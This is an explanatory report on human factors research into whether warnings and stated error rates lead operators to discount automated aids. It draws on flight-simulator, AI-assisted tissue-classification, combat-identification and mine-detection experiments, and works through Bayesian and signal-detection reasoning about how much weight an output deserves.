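# Do warnings make operators discount automated outputs known to be unreliable?

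## What does it mean to discount an automated output, and how much discounting is right?

An automated aid watches, measures or calculates something for a person and gives a result, such as an alarm in a control room, a route on a navigation screen, a risk score in a court file or an answer from a chatbot. Almost all such aids make mistakes, and manufacturers, employers and regulators commonly tell users so, hoping that people who know an output may be wrong will treat it with more care. Researchers in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies people working with machines, investigate whether people do. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as care, because someone who rejects every output has heeded the warning but may well make worse decisions than before.

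Suppose a courier drives a tall van with a navigation unit that proposes a route and chimes when a bridge ahead is too low for the van. The courier is the *operator*, the person who receives an automated output and decides what to do. The route and the chime are both outputs. The chime is also an *alarm*, a signal from the automation that something in the world needs attention. In everyday English the chime would be called a warning too, but in the stricter sense a *warning* is a notice that the automation's output may be wrong, such as a line in the manual about out-of-date bridge heights.

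The unit's *reliability* is the share of its outputs that are correct. *Reliance* means letting an output determine or influence the decision, and *discounting* means giving it less weight because of the unit's known failings. Discounting comes in degrees. A courier who hears the chime and slows down to read the height sign on the bridge has discounted the chime a little, while one who drives on without looking has discounted it completely.

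A chime before a bridge with ample clearance is a *false alarm*, and silence before a low one is a *miss*. A courier who accepts a wrong output shows *over-reliance*, and one who rejects a right output shows *under-reliance*. Following a bad direction into a one-way street is a *commission error*. Hitting a bridge because no chime sounded, although the height sign was in plain view, is an *omission error*. Alarm researchers similarly distinguish *compliance*, which is acting on a sounding alarm, from "reliance" in a narrow sense, which is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. A clearer name for the second is *trust in silence*.

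*Automation bias* means using an automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines it similarly, as the omission and commission errors that result from treating automated cues as a replacement for vigilance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The looser definition also covers people who do look for and weigh other evidence, such as a courier who stops, reads the height sign, thinks about it and still wrongly sides with the unit.

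*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its known failures warrant. Definitions usually also require that a performance failure follow, and some researchers hold that complacency can be inferred only after an error. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, considered this somewhat circular and pointed to the alternative of comparing how often people monitor with how often they ideally would. By that standard, a courier who never reads height signs is complacent even on days when nothing goes wrong. But when an aid is highly reliable and other work is pressing, checking it less may be rational, so calling an operator complacent fairly requires some idea of how much checking is right.

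### Kinds of warning, and what a warning can change

A warning can reach the courier through the manual, through on-screen text shown at startup or beside each route, or through an instructor who explains how the unit goes wrong and perhaps demonstrates it. The courier may read the manual months before meeting a low bridge. An on-screen warning appears within seconds of the decision, but it appears with good routes as well as bad ones. Training takes time and money, but the instructor can make the courier practise.

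A warning may change the courier's belief about the unit, how often he or she checks it against height signs or a paper map, and the decision to turn, stop or drive on. Each of these can change without the next. A courier may believe that the unit makes mistakes and still never look at a sign. Another may look and follow the unit anyway. A third may start ignoring the chime without checking anything, so that the decision changes with no new evidence behind it. A study that only asks people how far they trust an aid therefore measures belief but leaves out checking and the decision, which are what matter on the road.

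### Two flight-simulator experiments

Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study of pilots shows a wide gap between belief and decision. The pilots flew simulated trips in a "glass cockpit", where screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco on displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, and at one point the crew-alerting system, which displays engine faults as messages, displayed a message about an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of engine fire were available, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

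The same pilots had just shut the engine down on an alert message alone. In a questionnaire afterwards, they correctly answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, it would be safer not to shut the engine down.

Looking back on these simulations in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) described a "phantom memory" in which some pilots apparently remembered several indicators confirming the fire, and cited them to justify the shutdown, although the indicators had not been there. An operator's own account of having checked is therefore poor evidence of checking, which matters for anyone testing whether a warning works.

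The reminder those pilots received was about the other indicators and only implied that the alerting system could fail, so it was not quite a warning. In the other experiment, the caution was explicit. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid on a simpler simulated flight task. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and error rates.

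Eighty students took part, half of them with the aid. Each kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. The aid announced events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events over eight trials, the aid missed six and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted at another six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable and could give faulty information or fail to detect something, but that all the other instruments were 100% accurate. Given those instructions, the students clearly should have followed the gauge whenever it disagreed with the aid.

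On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), and 23% of the students followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt (about 41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%).

Disbelief in the warning does not explain this, because the students as a group thought the aid was less reliable than it was. They put its reliability at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for correct directives, when both figures were 94%. Three of the forty described the aid as 100% reliable, but even they estimated some failures when asked for numbers.

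The students did better overall with the aid than without it, although the abstract of the 1999 paper begins its findings with the unaided participants outperforming the others. According to the NASA report, students with the aid made 83.03 correct responses on the 88 events for which it worked properly, and students without it made 71.85. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.67 and 83.68. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students who used it were almost exactly as reliable as the aid itself. If anything, the totals seem to overstate how well the unaided group did, since it had no directives to follow and so could not make commission errors, and it got nearly full marks on the twelve events where the aid failed.

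So the aid helped the students, but they would have done even better if they had trusted their gauges at the right moments. People hope a warning will produce that further improvement.

### Testing whether a warning works

Neither experiment tests the effect of a warning. All forty students with the aid had heard that it could err, and they followed 65% of its wrong directives. We don't know what share of them unwarned students would have followed. The warning did nothing if that share would also have been 65%, and a fair amount if it would have been nearly 100%. A test needs to compare a warned group with an unwarned group working with the same outputs.

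The test also needs separate scores for right and wrong outputs. If the warned group rejects more of the aid's advice, that could be *selective discounting*, which means rejecting wrong outputs more than right ones, or *blanket discounting*, which means giving all outputs less weight. A single figure for "reliance" cannot distinguish the two. Counting errors only on wrong outputs cannot either, because a person who rejected everything would score perfectly. If the question is whether people should have the aid at all, the test also needs an unaided group.

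Another experiment in the NASA report comes closer to this design and compares several forms of caution. It used 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, on the same task. All of them heard that the aid was imperfect. One group also heard that they could verify its directives against the gauges and the map, and a second group heard that they must verify every directive. The third group heard that they must verify and also learned that people over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Across the three groups, half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

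Neither the on-screen word nor working in pairs changed the number of errors. Students who could verify followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives, and those who had to verify followed 3.31, a difference too small to count as an effect. Those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. Omission errors stayed at 1.85 out of six in every condition.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This result is consistent with the review, since the best group still followed 43% of the wrong directives. But that group followed a third fewer of them than the group with the ordinary instructions, which is a worthwhile improvement if the students still followed correct directives as often. Whether they did is unknown, because Skitka reported errors on wrong directives and on silent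 events in this experiment but gave no scores for correct directives. The students who learned about over-reliance may have looked at their gauges more often. They may also have become warier of everything the aid displayed. Every group had heard that the aid was fallible, so this experiment didn't measure the effect of that basic warning either.

### How much weight an alarm deserves

We need a standard to call a response over-reliance or under-reliance. That standard combines Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, with the harm done by each of the two possible mistakes.

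Suppose the courier's rounds pass 1,000 bridges, of which 5%, or 50, are too low for the van. The unit chimes at 90% of the low bridges and also at 20% of the harmless ones. That makes 45 true alarms (90% of 50) and 190 false ones (20% of 950). Of the 235 chimes, 45 have a low bridge behind them, which is 19%. This figure is the alarm's *positive predictive value*: the probability that there is a real problem, given that the alarm has sounded. In symbols, with *p* for the share of cases that have a problem, *h* for the share of problems at which the alarm sounds and *f* for the share of harmless cases at which it sounds,

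P(problem | alarm) = (*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

which here is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 0.19.

This figure is lower than most people would guess for an alarm that catches nine problems in ten. Harmless bridges outnumber low ones by nineteen to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms among them produces many more false chimes than true ones. The unit's overall reliability doesn't show this. It correctly chimes at 45 low bridges and correctly stays silent at 760 harmless ones, so 805 of its 1,000 outputs are right. A notice that "this unit is 80% reliable" would be accurate, but a courier would be badly wrong to conclude from it that four chimes in five are genuine.

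The formula also shows how much a warning should change the courier's belief. Suppose the courier first believes that the unit chimes at only 1% of harmless bridges. A chime would then mean an 83% probability of a low bridge. On learning that the true rate is 20%, the courier should lower that probability to 19%, which is a large discount in belief. An alarm that sounds equally often with and without a problem carries no information. If the unit chimed at 20% of low bridges and 20% of harmless ones, a chime would leave the probability at its original 5%, and the courier should behave as if the unit were switched off.

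Whether to respond to an alarm with a 19% chance of being real depends on the stakes. Let *M* be the loss from a missed problem and *N* the loss from a needless response. If the problem is real with probability *P*, the average loss is *P* × *M* from ignoring the alarm and (1 − *P*) × *N* from responding. Responding is better when *P* exceeds *N* / (*N* + *M*). If hitting a bridge is 20 times as bad as a needless detour, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Since 19% is far above that, the courier should take the detour at every chime, even though about four in five are false. If only a cheap plastic roof box is at risk and a miss is twice as bad as a detour, the threshold is 1/3, or 33%, and the courier should drive on.

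If a collision is 20 times as bad as a needless detour, obeying every chime is as bad as 290 needless detours (190 actual ones plus five unannounced collisions), while ignoring the unit is as bad as 1,000 (50 collisions). If a collision is only twice as bad, the totals are 200 for obeying and 100 for ignoring.

In the 20-to-1 case, the bar of 4.8% lies just below 5%, the probability of a low bridge before any chime. A courier with no unit would therefore do slightly better to go round every bridge, at a cost of 950, than to risk them all, at a cost of 1,000. The unit is useful mostly because of its silence. When it is quiet, the probability of a low bridge falls to 5 in 765, about 0.7%, and the courier can safely drive on. A warning that made the courier distrust the silence would remove most of the unit's value, even though everyone complains about the false chimes.

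It follows that a warning can work exactly as it should on the courier's beliefs and leave the decision unchanged, and that this can be the right result. An experimenter who saw the courier take the detour before the warning and after it would be mistaken to report that the warning had failed. (How operators actually treat alarms with many false ones among them is another matter, and they often depart from these sums.)

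Besides obeying or ignoring a chime, the courier can check it. If slowing down to read the height sign always settles the matter, checking is worthwhile as long as the loss from slowing down is smaller than the expected loss from the better of the other two choices. With a 20-to-1 loss ratio, the better choice is to obey, which loses 0.81 of a detour on average, so that is the most a check is worth. With a 2-to-1 ratio, the better choice is to ignore the chime, and the limit is 0.38 of a detour.

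The pilots' own questionnaire answers in the 1998 study count against defending them along these lines. An engine fire is much worse than a needless shutdown, so even a doubtful message might justify acting, but the pilots judged that with no other sign of fire it was safer not to shut the engine down. They could also check five other indicators with little effort. The students had even less of an excuse, because their gauges were infallible and on the same screen.

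### Selective and blanket discounting

The calculations so far treat all chimes as alike. Often an operator can tell good outputs from bad ones to some extent, and the benefit of discounting then depends on how accurately the operator rejects the bad ones. Suppose there are 100 outputs, each recommending one of two options, and 80 are right and 20 wrong. Accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, and rejecting an output means choosing the other option.

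| What the operator does | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects half the wrong outputs and nothing else | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects half the wrong outputs and also 10 right ones | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Rejects one output in ten at random | 2 | 8 | 74 |
| Rejects every second output at random | 10 | 40 | 50 |

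An operator can discount selectively without making more correct decisions overall. If 80 of 100 outputs are right, rejecting half of the 20 wrong ones raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 90, but wrongly rejecting 10 right ones brings it back to 80. This operator has rejected 50% of the wrong outputs and only 12.5% of the right ones, a ratio of four to one. Because there are four right outputs for every wrong one, that ratio is just enough to break even.

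The more reliable the aid, the better an operator must be at telling wrong outputs from right ones before rejecting any of them helps. When directives are right 94% of the time, as in the student experiment, the operator must be nearly sixteen times as likely to reject a wrong directive as a right one for rejections to increase the total number of correct decisions. This is easy for an operator who can see accurate gauges. It is impossible for one who knows only that the aid is fallible, so the rational choice is to accept every directive, even though some will be wrong. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the break-even ratio changes, as the courier's threshold did, but the operator still has to exceed it.

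A general warning applies to all 100 outputs equally, so it doesn't help the operator sort them. By itself, it can only make the operator more willing to reject outputs, and the two bottom rows of the table show the result. Any gain has to come from what the warning prompts the operator to do, such as checking the gauge. People do lose accuracy in this way. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people working with an automated aid under time pressure performed worse than the aid would have performed alone.

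### Is there a reliability below which an aid does harm?

Some aids are so unreliable that it might be better to withdraw them than to attach a warning. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon proposed that an aid with a reliability below about 70% leaves people worse off than no aid at all. Zhang and colleagues still cite this threshold, as a range of 70 to 75%.

The threshold may be a useful rule of thumb for designers, but there are good reasons to doubt that any single number could hold. Reliability, measured as the share of correct outputs, depends heavily on how common problems are. In the courier's case, a unit that never chimed would be right at 950 bridges out of 1,000. It would pass the threshold with 95%, compared with 80.5% for the working unit, but would be useless. The skill of the unaided operator matters too. An aid that is right 65% of the time could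 help someone who is right 55% of the time alone, but has little to offer someone who is right 97% of the time.

The threshold is also odd under Bayes' rule. A person who gave every output its proper weight would disregard a useless aid, so they could never do worse with an aid than without one, apart from the time and attention spent reading it. If poor aids do harm, it is because people give them too much weight or spend effort on them that the task needs. The threshold would then depend on operators' habits as much as on the aids themselves, and a warning that worked should lower it.

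Zhang and colleagues had 36 students judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students worked alone in one session, with an aid that was right 82% of the time in another, and with an aid that was right 50% of the time in a third. They received feedback after each of 1,200 trials, so they had ample opportunity to learn how reliable each aid was. Their correct answers were slower with the 50% aid than when they worked alone, even though by the argument above that aid should have changed nothing, because with two possible answers it was no better than guessing. The effect was small, but it is hard to explain except by the attention they gave to worthless advice. The 82% aid, well above the proposed threshold, made them no faster than working alone, but the researchers did find benefits from aids on the harder shapes.

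The two reliabilities are too far apart to show where a threshold lies, if there is one. The analysis also left out four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers took those scores as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task, but students who were engaged and believed the aid would have produced the same scores.

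## Does stating an error rate make people rely less on the output?

A manufacturer that knows how often an aid fails can state the rate in the warning. This should be more useful than saying the aid "can make mistakes", which could mean one error in five outputs or one in a thousand. Researchers test whether stating the rate makes people rely less on the aid by giving the same aid to people who have read its error rate and people who have not.

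Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran three experiments, one with a stated error rate and two with a general warning. They measured responses to right and wrong recommendations separately, and the third experiment included a group with no aid, so the series has nearly everything a proper test needs.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

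In the first experiment, 175 university students played clinicians looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the students had to call it positive or negative depending on which colour was more common. The share of dark cells was 80, 70, 60, 40, 30 or 20%, so the hardest pictures had 60% or 40%. The researchers left out the data of anyone who failed the practice round twice.

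The students then classified 60 pictures, each labelled with a simulated AI's recommendation. The label was right on 50 pictures and wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells. Before they began, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read neither figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded for simplicity. They also kept wrong recommendations out of the first ten trials, because early errors alone may make people distrust an aid. Finally, the students classified 25 more pictures without the AI. Five had 40% dark cells, like those the AI had got wrong, and five were evenly split between dark and light.

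With the AI on, the uninformed students made errors on 29% of the pictures with wrong labels, while those who had read "80% correct" made errors on 20% and those who had read "20% wrong" made errors on 13%.

Vicente and Matute divided the ten wrong recommendations into two blocks of five, and treated the five matching pictures from the unaided phase as a third block. The uninformed students made clearly more errors in the second block than in the first, while both informed groups made about as many as before. The only statistically significant difference between groups in any block was in the second, between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group (*p* = 0.022). With the AI off, the error rates were 7% for "20% wrong", 13% for "80% correct" and 19% for no figure, but these differences were not significant. The figure seems to have worked more by keeping students from growing reliant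 on the AI than by making them rely on it less.

Vicente and Matute write in their abstract that emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy. Their direct comparison does not support this, because the two framings were statistically indistinguishable in the second block (*p* = 0.997). They base the claim on one informed group differing reliably from the uninformed group while the other did not (*p* = 0.262), but two groups can easily fall on either side of a significance threshold without differing much from each other.

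The *p*-values also include a correction for comparing nine combinations of group and block, which makes statistical significance harder to reach. Without it, the "80% correct" group would also have differed significantly from the uninformed group (*t* = 2.45, *p* ≈ 0.015), but the two framings would still not have differed significantly from each other (*t* = 0.80, *p* ≈ 0.4). The most natural reading is that stating either figure helps a little, and that the experiment was too small to show whether the wording matters.

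Even the overall benefit is not very certain. When the researchers accounted for which colour stood for disease, the difference among the three groups over all ten wrong recommendations was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068).

On the other hand, stating a figure caused almost no extra errors where the AI was right. On the hard pictures with correct labels, students who had read "20% wrong" made errors 7% of the time, compared with 6% for "80% correct" and 5% for no figure. On the easier pictures, hardly anyone in any group made errors. Over all 60 pictures, this comes to about 57.9 correct answers for "20% wrong", 57.4 for "80% correct" and 56.6 for no figure, compared with 50 for the AI alone.

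The students discounted the aid selectively, and the task made this easy. They knew the rule and could see the picture, and in earlier work with this kind of task, people without any aid made errors on at most 6% of pictures. People who can do a task that well need only a reason to trust their own judgment. A doctor reading an ambiguous scan, or a driver on an unfamiliar road, may be no better than the aid at spotting its mistakes, and the same caution could then lead them to reject as many right outputs as wrong ones.

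### Knowing the error rate and following the AI anyway

After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group came closest to the true 16.7%, with an average of 22.3%. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. (The last figure may be partly an accident. If about eight of the 52 students had simply entered the 80 they remembered from the instructions, and the rest had answered like the "20% wrong" group, that would produce both the higher average and the wider spread of answers in this group.)

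The group with the best estimate of the error rate therefore followed the most wrong advice. Ignorance of the rate can't explain why they followed it, and correcting their belief about the rate would have achieved little. Similarly, the students in Skitka's earlier flight-task experiments thought their aid was considerably worse than it was, but still obeyed most of its wrong directives.

An accurate error rate may reassure people who already think an aid is worse than it is. The stated rate of 20% was barely lower than what the uninformed students worked out for themselves, so it is unlikely to have alarmed anyone into being more careful. More probably, it reminded students before the first picture that the labels needed checking. If so, a warning without a number might work nearly as well.

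### A warning without a number, and a group without an aid

Vicente and Matute tested such a warning on 198 people recruited online. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Of these people, 100 also read a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and could be biased and make erroneous recommendations. The rest of the task was as before, except that the AI was now wrong on all pictures with 60% dark cells.

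The third experiment used the same warning and had 243 participants. Of these, 81 read the warning and worked with the AI, 84 worked with the AI without a warning, and 78 read the warning and worked alone. The table gives error rates for all three experiments. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task. The AI wrongly found disease in one version and wrongly ruled it out in the other.

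| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the other hard pictures, where the AI was right | Errors on the first kind with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: read "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: read no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
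| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning roughly halved the errors, and the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005). Again, the warning did not increase errors on the pictures that the AI got right. Warned participants were also more likely to report afterwards that they had noticed AI errors (93%, against 82%), although the two groups' estimates of the number of errors did not differ significantly.

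The third experiment did not repeat this result while the AI was on. The warned group made errors on 32% of the pictures with wrong labels and the unwarned group on 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. The only obvious change for these two groups was an extra line telling them whether the AI was on or off, which doesn't seem enough to cancel the warning. In the second and third experiments combined, warned people made errors on about 24% of these pictures and unwarned people on about 32%. The combined result is probably a better guide to the warning's effect than either experiment alone, and it would mean that the warning prevents about a quarter of these errors.

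Vicente and Matute report a similar result from Vered and colleagues (2023), who told participants about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and that they were free to contradict its advice. The participants still followed its incorrect recommendations.

Vicente and Matute put more weight on the results from after the AI was turned off. People who had used it without a warning kept making its characteristic error more often than people who had never used it (*p* = 0.001), whereas warned people did not differ reliably from those who had never used it (*p* = 0.485). This evidence is indirect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other. But unwarned people made the error more often than warned people in all three experiments, by 14 points in the second and 9 points in the third. A warning may well do more to stop people from learning an AI's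 errors than to stop them from accepting its advice while they are using it.

The group that worked alone did best, classifying about 58 of the 60 pictures correctly, while both groups with the AI managed about 56. The AI reduced errors on one kind of hard picture from 13% to 5% or less, but it added far more errors on the other kind. Its reliability of 83% was well above the 70% below which Wickens and Dixon proposed that an aid does harm, but it still did harm because people were about 97% accurate without it. The warning did not remove that harm, and an employer who had measured the accuracy of both the AI and the unaided workers would have had good reason to switch the AI off.

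### Does it matter how the figure is framed?

The idea that "20% wrong" might work better as a warning than "80% correct" comes from a large literature on framing, which studies how equivalent descriptions lead people to different judgements. In a well-known example, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read it had a 50% failure rate.

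Vicente and Matute summarise work by two earlier groups of researchers who tried the same pair of figures on automated aids. Lacson and colleagues (2005) asked people to detect a signal letter among other letters, with an aid described as either 80% correct or 20% incorrect, and the description influenced how people used the aid. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) used the Desert Survival Problem, an exercise about what to do when stranded in a desert. People who had read about the AI's performance trusted it less and accepted fewer of its suggestions than people who had read nothing. Stating the performance as a 20% error rate or as 80% accuracy made no difference.

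Kim and Song's result fits the data from the tissue-picture study better than that study's own abstract does. In both studies, acceptance was lower with any figure than with none, and neither study showed a difference between the framings. It is a little odd that "80% correct" made people more cautious, since it reads like a recommendation. People may have assumed without much thought that the AI was close to perfect, and any figure below 100% made them reconsider. Kim and Song's acceptance rates don't show whether the rejected suggestions were bad.

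### Friend or foe

Human-factors researchers Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied stated figures in a task where the operator is much less sure of the answer. They used a simulated combat identification system, a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of the Canadian defence project that included their work, describes the device and the results.

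A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If a reply comes back, the target is a friend. Without one, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken, so this is when the device's reliability matters most.

Wang and colleagues measured reliance using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person tells enemies from friends, from *response bias*, how readily they shoot when in doubt. Researchers can calculate the best response bias from the device's reliability, the share of enemies among the targets, and how serious each kind of mistake is. A participant whose bias differs from the best one is relying on the device too much or too little.

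Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability on their own. According to Bryant's summary, those who learned the true figure showed appropriate trust and reliance. This is the most favourable result for stated figures in the literature on the subject. "Appropriate" means that the participants' overall readiness to shoot was close to the calculated best value, not necessarily that they could tell which of the silent targets were friends. A soldier with a perfectly adjusted response bias will still shoot some friends if the consequences and probabilities make that the best policy.

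In the same experiment, participants who believed the device was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly related. In more recent work with aviators, USAARL, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, describes a "belief-behavior gap", in which self-reported trust was not enough to predict how the aviators used automation. They complied more when their workload was higher. A stated error rate acts on belief, so other factors, such as trust and workload, can affect whether it changes the decision.

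### Finding mines with a known rate of false alarms

An overall error rate combines false alarms and misses, which call for different precautions. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when people learn the false alarm rate specifically. Seventy people, mostly students, searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. In two of the four blocks of trials, a recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

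In both of these blocks, half of the 100 images contained a mine, and the system was right on 83% of the images. In one block it gave false alarms on 6 (12%) of the 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. In the other it gave 12 false alarms (24%) and missed 5 mines. Before each block, one group learned which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate. The other group heard only that the system was imperfect and that its settings could change.

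Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, shows how much the setting should have mattered. At the lower setting, the system marked 39 real mines and six harmless spots, so 87% of its rectangles were right. At the higher setting, it marked 45 real mines and 12 harmless spots, so 79% were right. Doubling the false-alarm rate made an alarm only eight percentage points less likely to be correct. The absence of an alarm became more reliable, since the share of unmarked images that contained a mine fell from 20% (11 of 55) to 12% (five of 43). A person who considered only the doubled false-alarm rate would have judged the higher setting too harshly.

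The instructions made this mistake easier. The informed participants were told that false alarms would occur on 12% or 24% "of the trials", but these rates applied only to trials without a mine. The true rates across all trials were 6% and 12%. Researchers in the field doubled the false-alarm rate by wording it this way, and a manufacturer could easily do the same in a leaflet.

People who had not been told the error rate were more willing to report a mine when the system raised more alarms, while the informed group's willingness hardly changed. Knowing the rate therefore led people to discount the additional alarms. Yet the informed group was no better at telling mines from harmless objects, as it should have been if it had rejected mainly false alarms. This suggests that people discounted correct and false alarms more or less alike, although Knocton and colleagues did not report responses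 to correct and incorrect rectangles separately.

With the system on, people were right on 81 or 82% of the images. The system alone was right on 83%, and the same people reached 84% without it in their second unaided block, after some practice. As with the tissue pictures, the aid did little to help people who could do the task themselves, although nobody was nearly as accurate here as people were on the tissue pictures.

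The informed group also trusted the system more than the uninformed group did, which makes sense if operators value knowing what to expect. Knocton and colleagues regard this as a benefit, but it could also be a risk. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human‐Vehicle Collaboration*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the disclosure of reliability to people sharing control with an automated vehicle. They found that people who trusted the vehicle more tended to have less situational awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening around them. They called this negative correlation unusual, and it cannot show which caused which. Still, an error rate meant to make operators more careful may make them less careful if it reassures them.

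### Does a stated figure survive contact with the system?

A courier who reads that a navigation unit is wrong 20% of the time starts with that number, and after a month also has experience of using the unit. Psychologists who study choices between gambles have repeatedly found that people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds, but too little when they learn them by trying the gamble many times. This difference is called the *description–experience gap*.

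If the gap applies to warnings, a stated error rate would have its greatest effect before anyone has used the aid, and the effect would fade as correct outputs accumulate. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in automated alerts about phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. In this report's terms, the alerts are alarms, and the statement of how often they are right is the warning. Chen and colleagues note that most researchers had varied reliability only by having people use a better or worse system. They compared people who learned how reliable the alerts were by receiving them with people who read a description of their reliability, and measured trust, compliance with the alerts and the quality of the resulting decisions.

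The tissue experiments also address this question, because the informed students had both the description and the experience. Their caution did not fade over the 60 aided pictures, whereas the uninformed students, who had only experience, followed the AI more as they went along. This is what one would expect if a run of correct labels makes the occasional wrong one seem less important. The description also affected the students' beliefs, since the informed groups gave higher estimates of the error rate at the end. But a warning in a manual has to remain effective for years, while the second and third experiments took less than 15 minutes on average, and the first used the same task.

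How soon experience can correct a stated error rate depends on how well people track the aid's errors. Users' estimates are *sensitive* if they rise and fall with the aid's true reliability, and *calibrated* if they match it. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both, varying how long people use the aid and how conspicuous its errors are. Calibration was fair in the tissue experiments, but every group overestimated the error rate, with average estimates between 19 and 35% against a true rate of 16.7%.

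Those participants could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. In other settings, an error may be discovered weeks later or never, and then operators learn very little about the aid's reliability from using it.

The figure may also have been right when the manufacturer printed it and become wrong since. Map data go out of date, sensors wear out, and software updates change how a system behaves. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines this situation by reanalyzing data from 60 people. The aids started at 75 or 90% reliability, which then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 points without notice, and people had up to 100 trials to report any change.

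It is hard for an operator to tell from experience that an aid's reliability has changed. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes ten errors in 100 outputs on average, but chance alone will often make it seven or 13. If its reliability falls to 85%, the average rises to 15, with a usual range of about 11 to 19. Because the two ranges overlap, an operator who counted every error over 100 outputs could still not be sure that anything had changed. After 20 outputs, the expected difference is a single error. An operator in this position has little choice but to keep believing the printed figure.

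A false warning can also make people trust a system too little. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which people were explicitly warned that a fair model was biased. They were less likely to trust it, and the warning could outweigh the evidence from the model's own performance. An exaggerated error rate, like the one in the mine-detection instructions, might have a similar effect on operators who can't check it.

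### What one number can and cannot settle

A stated error rate is most useful to an operator who must combine their own evidence with the aid's. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, and an aid is right 80% of the time whichever is true, its recommendation makes one answer four times as likely as the other. If the operator's evidence favours the opposite answer by six to one, and the aid's errors are independent of the operator's, the combined odds are six to four for the operator's answer, so the operator should overrule the aid. If the aid is right 95% of the time, its recommendation favours its answer by 19 to one, and the operator should accept it.

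The operator has the same evidence in both cases, so the right choice depends only on the aid's reliability. An operator who doesn't know that reliability can choose well only by luck. This is presumably why stating it helped in the combat identification experiment, where participants had their own uncertain view of each target and needed to know how much weight to give the device's silence.

An operator who is told that 20% of outputs are wrong, but has no evidence about which ones, still does best to accept them all. They may easily conclude that they should reject about one in five, but doing that at random would make an average of 68 decisions in 100 correct instead of 80.

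An average error rate can also differ from the risk of error in every individual case. The AI in the tissue experiments was wrong on 16.7% of its recommendations overall, but it was wrong every time on one kind of picture and right every time on the other five. A student who applied the 16.7% figure to each picture would have trusted the 50 correct recommendations too little and the ten wrong ones far too much.

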